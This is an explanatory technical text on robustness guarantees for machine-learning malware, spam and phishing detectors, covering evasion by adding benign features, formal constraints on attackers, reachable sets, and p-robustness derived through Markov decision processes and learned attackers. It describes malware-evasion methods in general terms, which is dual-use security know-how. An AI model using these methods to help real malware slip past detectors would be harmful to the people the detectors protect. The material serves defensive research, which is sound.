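# Robustness guarantees for classifiers against an adversary with a stated set of capabilities

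## Classifiers, evasion and how an adversary's capabilities are written down

A classifier is a program that sorts objects into classes. Malware detectors, spam filters and phishing filters sort objects into two classes, malicious and harmless, and the people who make the malicious objects want the sorting to fail. When a detector flags a piece of malware, its maker can alter it and try again. The attempt is an evasion if the altered version passes the detector and still does its damage. A robustness guarantee is a statement that evasion is impossible, or possible only for a known share of objects, for any adversary who can make only the changes on a given list. The value of the guarantee depends on that list, so this section begins with how researchers write it down.

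More than twenty years ago, Lowd and Meek showed that a spammer could get a message past a filter by padding it with words common in legitimate mail. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces the same method through later detectors. Liang and colleagues got phishing pages past the classifier then used in the Chrome browser by inserting features of harmless pages. Šrndić and Laskov inserted content into malicious PDF files and lowered their scores on the detector PDFrate from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. In each of these attacks, the evidence of malice was still present, but the added content outweighed it.

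### Scores, thresholds and two spaces

Machine-learning classifiers compute with numbers, so every object must first be converted into a list of numbers. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects (programs, documents, images) the problem space and the set of number lists the feature space. A feature mapping φ takes an object z in the problem space and returns a feature vector x = φ(z) in the feature space. For Drebin, a 2014 Android malware detector used in much of this research, the vector is a row of ones and zeros that records which permissions, web addresses, operating-system calls and other components occur in an app.

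The classifier takes only x as input. It computes a score f(x), which is higher for objects that resemble malware, and flags the object when f(φ(z)) ≥ τ, where τ is the decision threshold. An evasion changes a malicious object z with f(φ(z)) ≥ τ into a version z′ that has the same malicious function but f(φ(z′)) < τ.

The mapping discards information. Herzog and colleagues measured this loss in 224,965 Android apps. A fixed vocabulary of 10,000 strings, a common choice for detectors like Drebin, kept a median of 28% of an app's strings in the year that supplied the training data and 27% afterwards. Two apps that differ only in the remaining strings get identical vectors, so no function of the vector can tell them apart. Nobody can work back from a vector to the one program that produced it, which matters a good deal for attackers.

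### Distance as a limit

Much of the theory of evasion comes from image recognition, where the usual limit on the adversary is a distance. The adversary may replace an image x with x + δ as long as some norm ‖δ‖, commonly the largest change to any single pixel, stays below a small number ε. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes a case that this limit fits. A fraudulent message posing as a bank's carries the bank's logo, and a spam filter checks whether the logo matches the sender's domain. The fraudster perturbs the logo so that the filter no longer recognises it. The perturbation has to be small because the victim will also see the logo, and visible damage would reveal the fraud.

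Nobody looks at a program's bytes, and Gimenez and colleagues argue that an attacker can change malware a great deal with hardly any loss of usefulness, provided it still steals the credentials or encrypts the disk. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) treats keeping the program working as a hard constraint and places only soft constraints on the total amount of change, since the result need not resemble the original. A limit on the size of the change, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, therefore excludes heavily padded programs that an attacker can easily produce and includes tiny alterations that stop the program from running, such as one wrong byte in an instruction.

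Sec-SVM, a hardened variant of the Drebin detector, spreads its weight over many features so that an adversary has to change more of them. It is more robust than Drebin if we count changed features. But Pierazzi and colleagues evaded Sec-SVM by transplanting code from harmless apps, and their attack worked with every app that their tool could modify without an error.

### The four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues describe what an attacker can do to a real object instead of specifying a distance. A transformation t turns an object z into another object, t(z) = z′. It adds, removes or modifies something, where a modification is a removal combined with an addition. Attackers apply transformations one after another, so the definitions deal with sequences t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. A sequence is valid if it meets four constraints.

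The transformations must be available, meaning that the attacker can carry them out automatically. This constraint determines whether the attacker can add, remove or edit content, and in which parts of the object. For example, an image's pixel values must remain integers from 0 to 255. For a program, an analyst might assume that the attacker can add operating system calls that have no effect but cannot delete existing ones.

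The result must preserve the semantics of the original, which for malware means its harmful function. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by testing. Two objects are equivalent relative to a suite of automated tests if they give the same result in every test. The definition is therefore only as strong as the suite, and Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, argue that the suites used in Android research have been weak. They reviewed ten earlier attacks and found that the evaluations mostly checked whether an altered app could be repackaged, installed and started. Malicious code often runs as a background service, with no effect on the screen, so an app can pass all of these checks after it has lost its malicious function. They conclude that researchers have overestimated the success rates of these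 attacks, and in their own test they compare execution logs and system-call traces from before and after the change. Scano and colleagues were presenting a rival attack and had an interest in the comparison, but the weakness they identify in the earlier checks doesn't depend on their measurements.

The result must also be plausible, meaning that a person inspecting it should believe it is genuine. This is hard to automate. Researchers have surveyed developers about whether altered source code looked human-written, and some make the result plausible by using only material from real programs.

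Finally, preprocessing must leave the altered object z′ unchanged. Before a classifier reads them, objects often pass through non-machine-learning filters, such as compression for images, noise reduction for audio, and dead-code removal for programs. The formal condition is A(z′) = z′ for every expected filter A. Pierazzi and colleagues include this condition because the features that are easiest to exploit tend to be fragile, and fragile features are usually the first to change when a defender improves the model.

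Applied to published attacks from several fields, the scheme also brings out what their designers had left open.

| Constraint | Images | Text | PDF files | Windows programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | New pixel values, integers from 0 to 255 | Changes to characters or words | Addition or removal of document elements | Addition of bytes to the file |
| Preserved semantics | Limit on distance | Similar characters, words of similar meaning | Malicious network activity still present in a test run | Malicious code unaffected |
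| Plausibility | Limit on distance | Short edit distance, user study | File still opens in a reader | Not considered |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Not considered | Not considered | Discussed, but not robust | Discussed, but not robust |

In the image column, a single limit on distance ensures both that the picture still shows the same thing and that the change is invisible, which partly explains why one number seemed enough in that field. In the other columns, a change can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

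Later researchers have kept the scheme. *REPLICANT* (2026), which studies attacks that learn their own strategy, uses the same four criteria. Herzog and colleagues also use them, but allow only one kind of transformation, addition.

### Why a feature vector is not yet a program

An attacker on an image classifier can calculate how the score depends on each pixel and adjust the pixels accordingly. This usually doesn't work for programs, because the mapping φ from programs to feature vectors has no inverse and no useful derivative. The derivative isn't useful because features such as "this permission is present" jump between 0 and 1. The attacker therefore faces the inverse feature-mapping problem. They may know that a vector x + δ would pass but have no way to build a program with that vector, and such a program may not exist.

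Real changes also bring company. Suppose an attacker wants to add one operating-system call because the classifier treats it as a sign of harmlessness. The call needs valid parameters, and it may need a library that the program did not import before. Each of these can switch on features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and write them as a vector η, so that the altered object has the vector

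φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker wanted. The side effects follow no particular direction. If the desired call lowers the score by 2 and the new library raises it by 1.5, the attacker has gained half a point, and with a different library might have lost ground. The same piece of code can even produce different side effects in two host programs, so the attacker can seldom calculate them in advance and has to search among real transformations instead.

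Pierazzi and colleagues proved two theorems about how the spaces relate. Let Ω stand for the constraints on feature vectors that follow from the constraints on real objects. An evading object can exist only if some vector that satisfies Ω gets a passing score, because the object's own feature vector must satisfy Ω and pass. The converse does not always hold, because a passing vector may not belong to any real object. It does hold if the attacker's transformations can produce every vector that satisfies Ω. Pierazzi and colleagues consider this true of images, because the attacker can set each pixel independently. It is generally false for software.

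Since the feature vector of every real program must satisfy Ω, a defender who proves that no vector satisfying Ω gets past the classifier has also proved that no real program does, without having to build one. If Ω forbids a feature that real changes add as a side effect, the proof misses some vectors the attacker can produce. Ω must therefore never be too strict, but it can safely be too generous, which only makes the proof harder.

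### Capability set, budget and reachable set

To prove robustness against an adversary, we must define its capabilities precisely enough to quantify over them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues do this with a capability set C, which lists the transformations the adversary can perform. They studied a machine-learning model of a type used in a commercial antivirus product. The model's input is a report on what a program did when run in an isolated test environment. The report has 13 categories of entry, including files written, registry keys read, commands executed and system functions resolved. The adversary can add entries in every category and replace entries in every category except system functions, where a replacement might break the program. It cannot remove entries, because that would require changing the source code, which the threat model excludes.

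The other ingredient is the budget T, the largest number of transformations that the adversary may apply to one object. C and T together fix the reachable set of a starting object z, which consists of z itself and everything that the adversary can make from it:

R(z) = { tₖ(… t₂(t₁(z)) …) : k ≤ T and every tᵢ belongs to C }

Reachable sets grow quickly. Ten transformations and a budget of ten allow about 11 billion sequences. Many of these produce the same object, but real transformations usually also have free parameters, such as the text of an added string. Checking the members of R(z) one at a time is therefore rarely practical.

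Gimenez and colleagues set no budget on the number of steps an adversary can take. They write P ≼ P′ if the transformations in the list can turn program P into program P′ in any number of steps. This relation is reflexive, because the adversary may do nothing, and transitive, because one sequence of transformations can follow another. It need not be symmetric, because an adversary who can only add to a program cannot undo its additions. A budget of T steps would break transitivity, because two sequences of T steps may lead to a program that takes 2T steps to reach. Whether to set a budget therefore depends partly on whether the proof technique needs transitivity or finiteness.

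What the adversary knows does not affect R(z). Knowing the classifier's weights helps an attacker find an evasion among the reachable objects, but it cannot add one to R(z). Herzog and colleagues use this separation when they test their detector against several attackers who share one capability set but differ in strategy and knowledge. A proof about the whole of R(z) holds against every attacker with that capability set, including those whose methods nobody has thought of yet.

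The contents of C, by contrast, depend on a judgement about who the adversary is. Gimenez and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a Windows program automatically, but removing one of its static imports requires the source code, which someone who rents malware may not have. Herzog and colleagues accept that removal and obfuscation are feasible for an Android attacker but exclude both from their scope. Such decisions are unavoidable, and readers can learn more about what a guarantee covers from them than from the theorem.

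### One object, a share of objects, every flagged object

The narrowest claim concerns one object. A detector is robust at z if every malicious variant in R(z) scores at least τ. An analyst studying a particular piece of ransomware may want exactly this, but the claim does not establish robustness at any other file, however similar.

A robustness claim about a population gives the share of its objects for which evasion fails. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call a classifier p-robust for a capability set if the best possible adversary with those capabilities fails with probability p over the starting objects. They derive p by treating evasion as a sequential decision problem. A value of 0.95 would mean that for about 950 out of 1,000 starting programs, nothing the adversary can do evades the classifier. Because p depends on the population as well as the classifier, it changes if a new malware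 family appears with half of its members close to the threshold, even if the weights and the capability set stay the same.

Gimenez and colleagues aim at the universal claim. In their definition a classifier f with threshold τ is robust if, for all programs P and P′ with P ≼ P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

This condition covers every program that the classifier flags, including those that nobody has written yet, so it implies robustness at each of them. Robustness on a test sample does not imply the condition, because a detector that withstands the adversary on all of 10,000 test programs may still fail on the next one.

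Even the universal claim is conditional, because it means only that flagged programs stay flagged. A classifier that flags everything or nothing therefore satisfies the definition. In the experiments of Pierazzi and colleagues, the hardened detector Sec-SVM flagged 4,108 of 5,952 malicious test apps, while the ordinary version flagged 5,330. Even with a proof for every app that Sec-SVM flagged, the other 1,844 would have passed without any attack. A report should therefore give the detection rate alongside any robustness figure, and specify whether a share p is of all malicious objects or only of those the classifier catches when there is no attack.

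### Attacks and certificates

An attack shows that an evasion exists by producing one. A certificate proves that none exists in a specified set, in some cases statistically, with a stated probability of error. The most common experimental result is an attack that fails to find an evasion. *Phantomware* (2026), a work on generating training data for malware detectors, notes that a given program may have no evading variant. An attack can also fail because its search missed a variant that does exist, and unless the search was exhaustive, the failure does not show which of these happened.

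Together, attacks and certificates give upper and lower bounds on p. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 malicious programs, the best attack so far makes 120 of them evade detection, and a certification method proves robustness for 700. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of starting objects that this one attack turns into evasions, is 12%. The value of p lies between 0.70 and 0.88, and the remaining 180 programs are undecided. Stronger attacks and sharper proofs can only narrow this range. Reporting 0.88 as the detector's robustness assumes that the adversary cannot make any of the 180 undecided programs evade detection.

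Mistakes in the four constraints affect the upper figure and the certificate differently. If 40 of the 120 altered programs no longer do any harm, which is the kind of failure that Scano and colleagues suspect, those 40 are not evasions and the upper figure was too low. Weak tests do not invalidate a certificate, because a proof that covers broken and implausible variants along with working ones still holds for the working ones. A defender can therefore leave out the tests for function and plausibility and certify everything that the transformations produce, although some programs will then fail certification only because of variants that no attacker could use. But if an available transformation is missing from C, the certified set is too small, and the proof, though correct, is about a weaker adversary than the real one.

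### Detection relative to a class of obfuscations

Guarantees relative to a list of changes also exist for detectors that learn nothing from data. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2007) defines them for detectors that search for variants of known malware. In the paper, an obfuscation O rewrites a program but keeps its malicious behaviour, for instance by reordering the code or renaming the variables. A detector D receives a program P and a known piece of malware M, and outputs D(P, M) = 1 if it classifies P as containing M or a disguised version of M. The detector is complete for O if, for every M, it outputs 1 whenever P contains O(M), so the obfuscation causes no false negatives. It is sound for O if, for every M, it outputs 1 only when P contains O(M), so there are no false positives.

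Completeness is close to the universal claim of Gimenez and colleagues, but stricter. Their definition allows a robust classifier to miss malware from the start, as long as whatever it has flagged stays flagged, while a complete detector must detect that malware too.

Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a detector that declares every program infected with every malware is complete for all obfuscations, as Dalla Preda and colleagues note. They found a general condition that guarantees completeness but no matching one for soundness. They also analyzed how an existing detector, which compares what instructions do rather than how they look, handles a list of common obfuscations. It is complete for code reordering, the insertion of instructions without effect and variable renaming, but not for the substitution of equivalent commands. The proofs assume perfect helper programs, called oracles,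 such as one that extracts from any executable the graph of possible paths through its code. Real tools for this make errors, since even translating machine code back into readable instructions is difficult.

One result in that work is a precursor of the reachable set. Dalla Preda and colleagues call an obfuscation conservative if the program's original sequence of effects on its variables and memory survives inside the obfuscated program's sequence, which may be longer. Applying two conservative obfuscations in succession gives another conservative obfuscation. A detector that is complete for the whole class therefore withstands any number of them in any order, which amounts to a guarantee against an adversary with an unlimited budget.

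The 2008 journal version also explains why a guarantee needs a list. Malware detection is undecidable in general, and Dalla Preda and colleagues conclude from this that someone can design an obfuscation to defeat any given detector. The exception is a detector that flags everything, which is useless. No other detector can be robust against every change that preserves behaviour, but robustness against a stated class of changes is still possible. Ordinary signature matching, which looks for known sequences of instructions, does poorly even by that standard. Dalla Preda and colleagues prove that it is generally sound but not complete.

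### A toy detector

A small invented detector is enough to try the definitions on. Its feature mapping counts two things in a program. The number a counts suspicious imports, system functions that the program borrows from libraries and that malware often uses. The number b counts harmless strings, pieces of text typical of ordinary software. The score is 2a − b and the threshold is 3, so the detector flags a program exactly when

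2a − b ≥ 3.

The capability set contains only the addition of one harmless string. This addition changes (a, b) to (a, b + 1), does not change the program's behaviour and has no side-effect features. The adversary cannot remove a string or add or remove an import.

The minus sign lets harmless material cancel suspicious material, as can also happen in real detectors. Herzog and colleagues show that when their input is a list of which features are present and absent, linear models and standard neural networks begin by adding up one learned contribution per feature. Enough harmless features can then outweigh malicious ones that are still present.

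The adversary has two malicious programs. One starts at (a, b) = (3, 1) and scores 5, and the other starts at (6, 0) and scores 12, so the detector flags both before the adversary changes them.

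## Evasion as a Markov decision process and the p-robustness theorem

The toy detector's adversary has little to decide, because its capability set contains only one kind of change. Real capability sets contain many, and the effect of a change often depends on the changes before it, so the attacker has to choose one, look at the result and choose again. The standard mathematical model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). Tsingenopoulos and colleagues define p-robustness in terms of "the best possible adversary", and they use an MDP to express that adversary as something one can in principle calculate.

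### Evasion in the terms of a decision process

In a Markov decision process (MDP), a state describes the current situation, and an action is one of the choices available in it. Each action brings a numerical reward and leads to a next state, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The process ends after a number of steps called the horizon.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. Whether a process meets this restriction depends on what its state includes. In chess, for example, the positions of the pieces are not enough, because a player may castle only if the king has not moved before, and the board does not show this. The state must also record whether the king has moved.

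A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value of a state s under π, V^π(s), is the expected total reward from s onwards. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s, and an optimal policy achieves it from every state.

Evasion fits these terms as follows.

| Term | Evasion in general | Toy detector |
|---|---|---|
| State | Current object z and number k of transformations left | Counts (a, b) and k |
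| Action | Apply a transformation from C, or stop | Add one harmless string, or stop |
| Transition | z becomes t(z), and k falls by 1 | (a, b) becomes (a, b + 1), and k falls by 1 |
| Reward | 1 when the score first drops below τ, otherwise 0 | 1 when 2a − b first drops below 3 |
| Horizon | Budget T | 5 or 10 in the examples below |

The process stops at the first evasion, so the adversary can collect the reward only once. *J-P* (2024), a technical report on probabilistic programs, gives the general form of this construction. It redirects every transition out of a target state to a new state where nothing more happens, and defines the probability of reaching a target as an expected reward in the altered process. Problems with this kind of reward are called reachability problems. In evasion, the targets are the malicious objects that pass the classifier, and V* of a starting state is the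 highest probability of evasion that C and T allow.

To calculate V*, start from the end, where no transformations are left, and work backwards:

- V*(z, k) = 1 if z already passes the classifier.
- V*(z, 0) = 0 if the classifier flags z.
- Otherwise V*(z, k) is the maximum, over all t in C, of Σ Pr(z′ | z, t) · V*(z′, k − 1), where the sum runs over the possible results z′.

The last line is a case of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a decision through the values of the situations it can lead to. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that maximal reachability probabilities can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the process. Here, however, the states are all the objects in the reachable sets, so for a real detector nobody can fill in the whole table of values. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that look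 for a good policy by trial and error, visits only a small part of the table.

### Theorem 4.1 and its proof

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues presented their theorem at the security conference RAID in 2024. Under this theorem, a classifier is robust with probability p to evasion by an adversary with capability set C if and only if the optimal policy in the corresponding MDP has an expected reward of 1 − p.

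The proof first defines the adversary's reward for an episode, which is one run of the process from one starting program. The reward is 1 if the adversary evades at some step after the start, which ends the episode, and 0 if it has not evaded by the maximum horizon.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues next claim that the task is an MDP. They match the actions one to one with the transformations in C, and the states with the points that valid programs occupy in the classifier's internal representation. Applying a transformation to a state leads to exactly one successor, which depends only on that state and transformation, so the process is deterministic and has the Markov property.

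The rest is arithmetic. Every episode ends with a reward of 0 or 1, so the expected reward is

0 · P(the adversary fails) + 1 · P(the adversary evades) = P(the adversary evades).

If this is 1 − p under the optimal policy, the best adversary fails with probability p, which is the definition of p-robustness. The converse follows from the same equation.

With the budget and the starting population written in, the theorem becomes

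p = 1 − E[V*(s₀)],

where s₀ = (z, T) is a starting object with its full budget and E is the average over the population of starting objects. The original statement mentions neither T nor the population. They enter only in the proof, as the maximum horizon and as the episodes over which it averages, but p depends on both of them.

Much of this follows from the definitions. If p is the probability that the best adversary fails, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then the best adversary's expected reward is 1 − p, whether the task is evading a classifier or something else.

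The main step is the reduction to a decision process, which assumes that the best policy does as well as any adversary with the same C and T. This assumption needs an argument because an adversary might remember every version it has tried or randomize its choices, and a policy as defined above can do neither. Known results about MDPs show that neither ability helps. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) explains that if the state has the Markov property, the best policy based only on the state is as good as the best policy based on the complete history. For reachability, *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* adds the classical result that randomizing does not raise the maximum probability either. That result is about reaching a target eventually, which *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) distinguishes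 from reaching it within k steps. It carries over to a limited budget once the state includes the number of transformations left, because an adversary in a state with k = 0 can make no more transformations.

The reduction is also general, because Tsingenopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about the classifier and assume only that C's transformations preserve the program's function.

The proof is imprecise in writing the expected reward as an average over N episodes, because for finite N that average is only an estimate. The error is easy to bound if the starting programs are a random sample. For example, if an optimal policy evades the classifier from 50 of 1,000 starting programs, its evasion rate in the population is within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%, at 95% confidence. Finding an optimal policy is much harder than bounding this error.

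### When every change has one outcome

In a deterministic process, the sum in the Bellman equation has a single term, and the last line of the calculation shortens to

V*(z, k) = max over t in C of V*(t(z), k − 1).

With no transformations left, every value is 0 or 1. The maximum of a set of zeros and ones is also 0 or 1, so by induction the same holds for any number of transformations left, up to T. Each starting object therefore has value 1 if its reachable set R(z) contains an evading object, and 0 otherwise. The probability in "robust with probability p" comes entirely from the draw of the starting object, and p is the share of the population whose reachable sets contain no evading object.

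For the toy detector this takes only a few lines. An addition lowers the score by 1, and an evasion needs a score below 3. A program with score s therefore evades after s − 2 additions. That makes 3 additions for the program at (3, 1), with its score of 5, and 10 for the program at (6, 0), with its score of 12. If the two programs count equally, the results are:

| Budget T | V* for (3, 1) | V* for (6, 0) | p |
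|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 to 9 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same detector is robust with probability 1/2 at a budget of T = 5 and with probability 0 at T = 10. A published value of p is therefore close to meaningless without its budget.

In the deterministic case, the adversary also does not need to react to anything. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) uses the fact that in a deterministic MDP, each strategy that does not randomize produces one fixed history. For each starting program, an attacker could therefore write down the whole sequence of transformations in advance and do just as well as with a policy that inspects every intermediate version. The problem is then to determine whether a path of at most T steps leads from z to an object that passes. Any exhaustive search method could do this. Reinforcement learning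 has only a practical advantage, which is that a learned policy can apply what worked on one program to the next, whereas a search starts afresh each time.

### When a change can have several outcomes

A transformation may be unreliable, as when a tool that inserts material into a program fails on some attempts, and a detector may be partly random. In either case, V* can take any value between 0 and 1, and an individual program has a probability of evasion.

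Suppose that in the toy example each attempt to add a string succeeds with probability 1/2 and uses up one step of the budget either way. At T = 5, the program at (3, 1) evades if at least three of five attempts succeed, which has probability 1/2. The program at (6, 0) still cannot evade. The average of V* is 1/4, so p is 3/4, up from 1/2 in the deterministic version. At T = 10, the first program evades with probability of about 0.945. The second evades only if all ten attempts succeed, which has probability 1/1,024. This makes p about 0.53, compared with 0 in the deterministic version.

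A p of 3/4 can now mean either that a quarter of all programs always evade and the rest never do, or that every program evades one time in four. The difference matters if the attacker can start over from the original program with a fresh budget. In five independent attempts, a program with V* = 1/2 evades at least once with probability 31/32, while one with V* = 0 never evades, however many attempts the attacker makes. When the transitions are random, the description of the adversary must therefore include the number of attempts as well as C and T.

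Whether transitions are random depends partly on how an analyst writes down the transformations. "Replace this file name with a random string" is one action with many possible outcomes. "Replace this file name with the string s", for each possible s, is a huge number of actions with one outcome each. An adversary who can choose the string does at least as well as one who gets a random string, since the best outcome is never worse than the average. If one string in a thousand gets a program past the classifier, a single random replacement has a value of 0.001 and a single chosen one has a value of 1. For a population of such programs, p would be 0.999 against an adversary limited to one random replacement and 0 against one who chooses the string. The proof of Theorem 4.1 assumes each transformation has one outcome, but the agent that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained picks only the manner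 of replacement and leaves the exact text to chance. A value of p for that agent's actions may therefore not hold for an attacker who picks the text.

### What the state has to contain

The theorem applies only if the state includes everything that affects the next transition or the reward. This includes the remaining budget, which is easy to forget. In the toy example with T = 3, an adversary might reach (3, 3) with one addition left, or waste a step and reach it with none. The same program has value 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

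*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a process with a time limit as a stack of ordinary MDPs, one for each time step, in which every action leads to the next MDP. An agent that does not know the time cannot tell which MDP it is in. One of the paper's examples shows that the best action can depend on the time left. A car is stuck in a slow queue on the way to an exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

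When a car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better than staying in the queue, because it succeeds with probability 0.8 rather than 0.5. With two steps left, it is better to stay in the queue first and overtake only if necessary, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking at once, and again if the car has neither moved nor crashed, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. This is also the best result possible for a policy that does not depend on the time left, even if it mixes the two actions at random. An attacker faces the same choice between a cautious change that often does nothing and a more effective one that sometimes ruins the program. An evaluator whose agent could not observe the remaining budget would report p = 0.12 for this case, although the true value is 0.10.

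The error in this example makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Any policy that someone actually runs will generally err in this direction, because having less information cannot raise the best evasion rate. An agent's own value estimates can err the other way. In another experiment by Pardo and colleagues, an agent on a grid had three steps to reach a goal. Without a clock, it assigned positive values to squares from which it could not reach the goal in time, and kept heading for the goal from them. Estimating p from an agent's learned values instead of counting evasions could therefore give an error in either direction.

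Other information missing from the state is harder to spot. Suppose a detector records submitted files and blocks anything that resembles an earlier one. Whether a variant passes then depends on everything the attacker has submitted before, so the state has to include that record. A vendor who retrains the detector during an attack causes a similar problem.

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 computer security papers that use deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent policies or values. They found an incorrect MDP model of the task in 17 papers and minor modelling errors in another 6. They also tested how a defective state description affects the performance of Link, an existing agent that learns to construct inputs that expose vulnerabilities in web pages. Link's original state description gave identical values to some inputs that differed.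 Giving these inputs distinct values required adding only 6 numbers to the original 47. Over 20 training runs, the average share of vulnerabilities found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the size of the gain is uncertain. If the original agent had been the only test of those web pages, its failures to find vulnerabilities would have made the pages look more secure than they were.

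For the theorem, the safe choice of state is the complete object, the remaining budget and any memory that the detector has. A compressed description is adequate only if objects with the same description have the same future under every sequence of transformations. Equal classifier scores do not guarantee this, because two programs may have the same score while only one contains an entry that the attacker can replace. The agent of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues receives a summary of 32 numbers from the classifier's last internal layer, and they assume in their proof that such a representation distinguishes between valid programs.

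### Which reward the policy has to maximise

A reward given only for evasion is hard to learn from, because an untrained agent may never receive it. Researchers therefore often reward progress as well, or penalise delay. These changes create a different MDP with its own optimal policy, while Theorem 4.1 is about the original MDP.

Even a small penalty for each addition can make the estimate of p wrong. Suppose the toy adversary receives 1 for evading and loses 0.15 for every addition. Evading from (3, 1) earns 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Evading from (6, 0) earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the optimal policy stops at once and accepts 0. At T = 10 this policy evades with one of the two programs, which suggests that p is 1/2, when its true value is 0.

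Rewarding each fall in the classifier's score is less harmful. The rewards in an episode add up to the starting score minus the final score. If every transformation has one outcome, and there is no penalty or discount, a policy that maximises this sum will evade whenever evasion is possible, since any passing object has a lower score than any flagged one. This is no longer guaranteed when outcomes are random. Suppose a program has a score of 5 in the toy detector, with one step left. One change always lowers the score to 3, which is still flagged. Another lowers it to 2, which passes, half the time and otherwise does nothing. The first change gives a reward of 2 and the second an average of 1.5, so the policy chooses the first, even though only the second can evade.

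Discounting is the most common substitution, because it is part of the standard definition of reinforcement learning. The agent multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. If transitions are deterministic and only evasion is rewarded, the agent still evades whenever it can, using the shortest sequence of actions that works. But its expected reward is no longer 1 − p. With γ = 0.99 and T = 10, the two toy programs have discounted values of 0.99² ≈ 0.980 and 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914. Using their average as the expected reward in the theorem would give a robustness of about 5%, when the detector's true robustness is 0.

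When transitions are random, discounting can also make the agent choose the wrong action. For example, one change might evade immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise destroy the program, while a slower route always evades at the twentieth step. At γ = 0.99 the slow route has a discounted value of 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83, which is less than 0.9, so the agent chooses the risky change. It then fails one time in ten with a program that the best adversary always gets past the classifier. Raising γ to 0.995 corrects this case, but the agent makes the same mistake if the slow route takes forty steps.

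No discounted reward scheme fixed before the transition probabilities are known removes the difficulty in every case. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that for some sets of states and actions, every such scheme fails under some transition probabilities, because a policy that is optimal for the scheme is not optimal for reaching the target. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) cites a later result that rules out translations that preserve even near-optimality. One known workaround is to solve a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1, but it guarantees the right answer only in the limit and not after any particular amount of training. For a finite process with known probabilities, some γ below 1 is always high enough, but an evaluator who knew the probabilities in that detail would have little need to learn by trial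 and error.

Even with the right reward, the policy has to be optimal. Any policy π that an evaluator finds satisfies V^π ≤ V*, so it yields only

p ≤ 1 − E[V^π(s₀)].

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues invoke the policy gradient theorem at this point in their proof, which gives a formula for the direction in which to adjust a policy's parameters to increase the expected reward. Repeated adjustment can end at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be better. The search is also limited to policies that one particular neural network can represent, and the best of these may fall short of V*.

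McFadden and colleagues, two of whom co-authored Theorem 4.1, write that reinforcement learning can give probabilistic guarantees of robustness "at convergence", meaning once training has settled on a stable strategy, which they say may be sub-optimal. Only 19 of the 66 papers they reviewed fully demonstrated convergence. Checking for convergence is useful because a policy that is still improving is not optimal. But a stable, sub-optimal policy only bounds V* from below, as any other attack does, and a guarantee requires a separate method that bounds V* from above.

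### Which objects the average covers

The average in p = 1 − E[V*(s₀)] is over starting objects, so a claim about a population needs a sample from that population. If four fifths of the malware in circulation resembled (3, 1) and one fifth resembled (6, 0), the toy detector's p at T = 5 would be 0.2 instead of 0.5. Safety rules did not allow an internet connection in Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' test environment, so they ran malware from three families that show their malicious behaviour without one. Malware that waits for instructions from a server could have a different p.

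They also started only from reports that the classifier labelled correctly, which is standard practice. If a detector flags 80% of malicious programs and has p = 0.95 among those, it withstands the adversary on 76% of all malicious programs.

Even with a perfectly representative sample, p is an average over randomly drawn programs. A defender may care more about how many attacks succeed, and attackers choose which programs to send. With deterministic transitions and p = 0.95, one program in twenty has an evading variant. An attacker who finds one such variant can send it to a million people, and the detector will miss every copy.

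## What a learned attacker can show

Because nobody can calculate p exactly for a real detector, researchers train a program to play the adversary and count how often it succeeds. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did this with the antivirus model described earlier, then retrained the model on the altered malware until the attacks stopped working, a method they call AutoRobust. When the attacker could make up to 1,000 changes, its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 73.8% to zero. The strength of this result as evidence about the best possible adversary depends on how the attacker learned and what it could do.

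### Learning a policy by trial and error

AutoRobust's attacker is a reinforcement-learning agent. Its policy is a neural network that takes a description of the state and outputs a probability for each action. At first the agent's choices are close to random. After each batch of episodes, training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers that of the others. Since a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, the agent can also act in states it has never visited.

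If only evasion earns a reward, an untrained agent may never receive one. The toy program at (6, 0) needs ten additions to evade detection. An agent that adds a string or stops with equal probability at each step makes all ten about once in 1,024 episodes. There is a 38% chance that 1,000 practice episodes contain no evasion, in which case the agent learns nothing from them.

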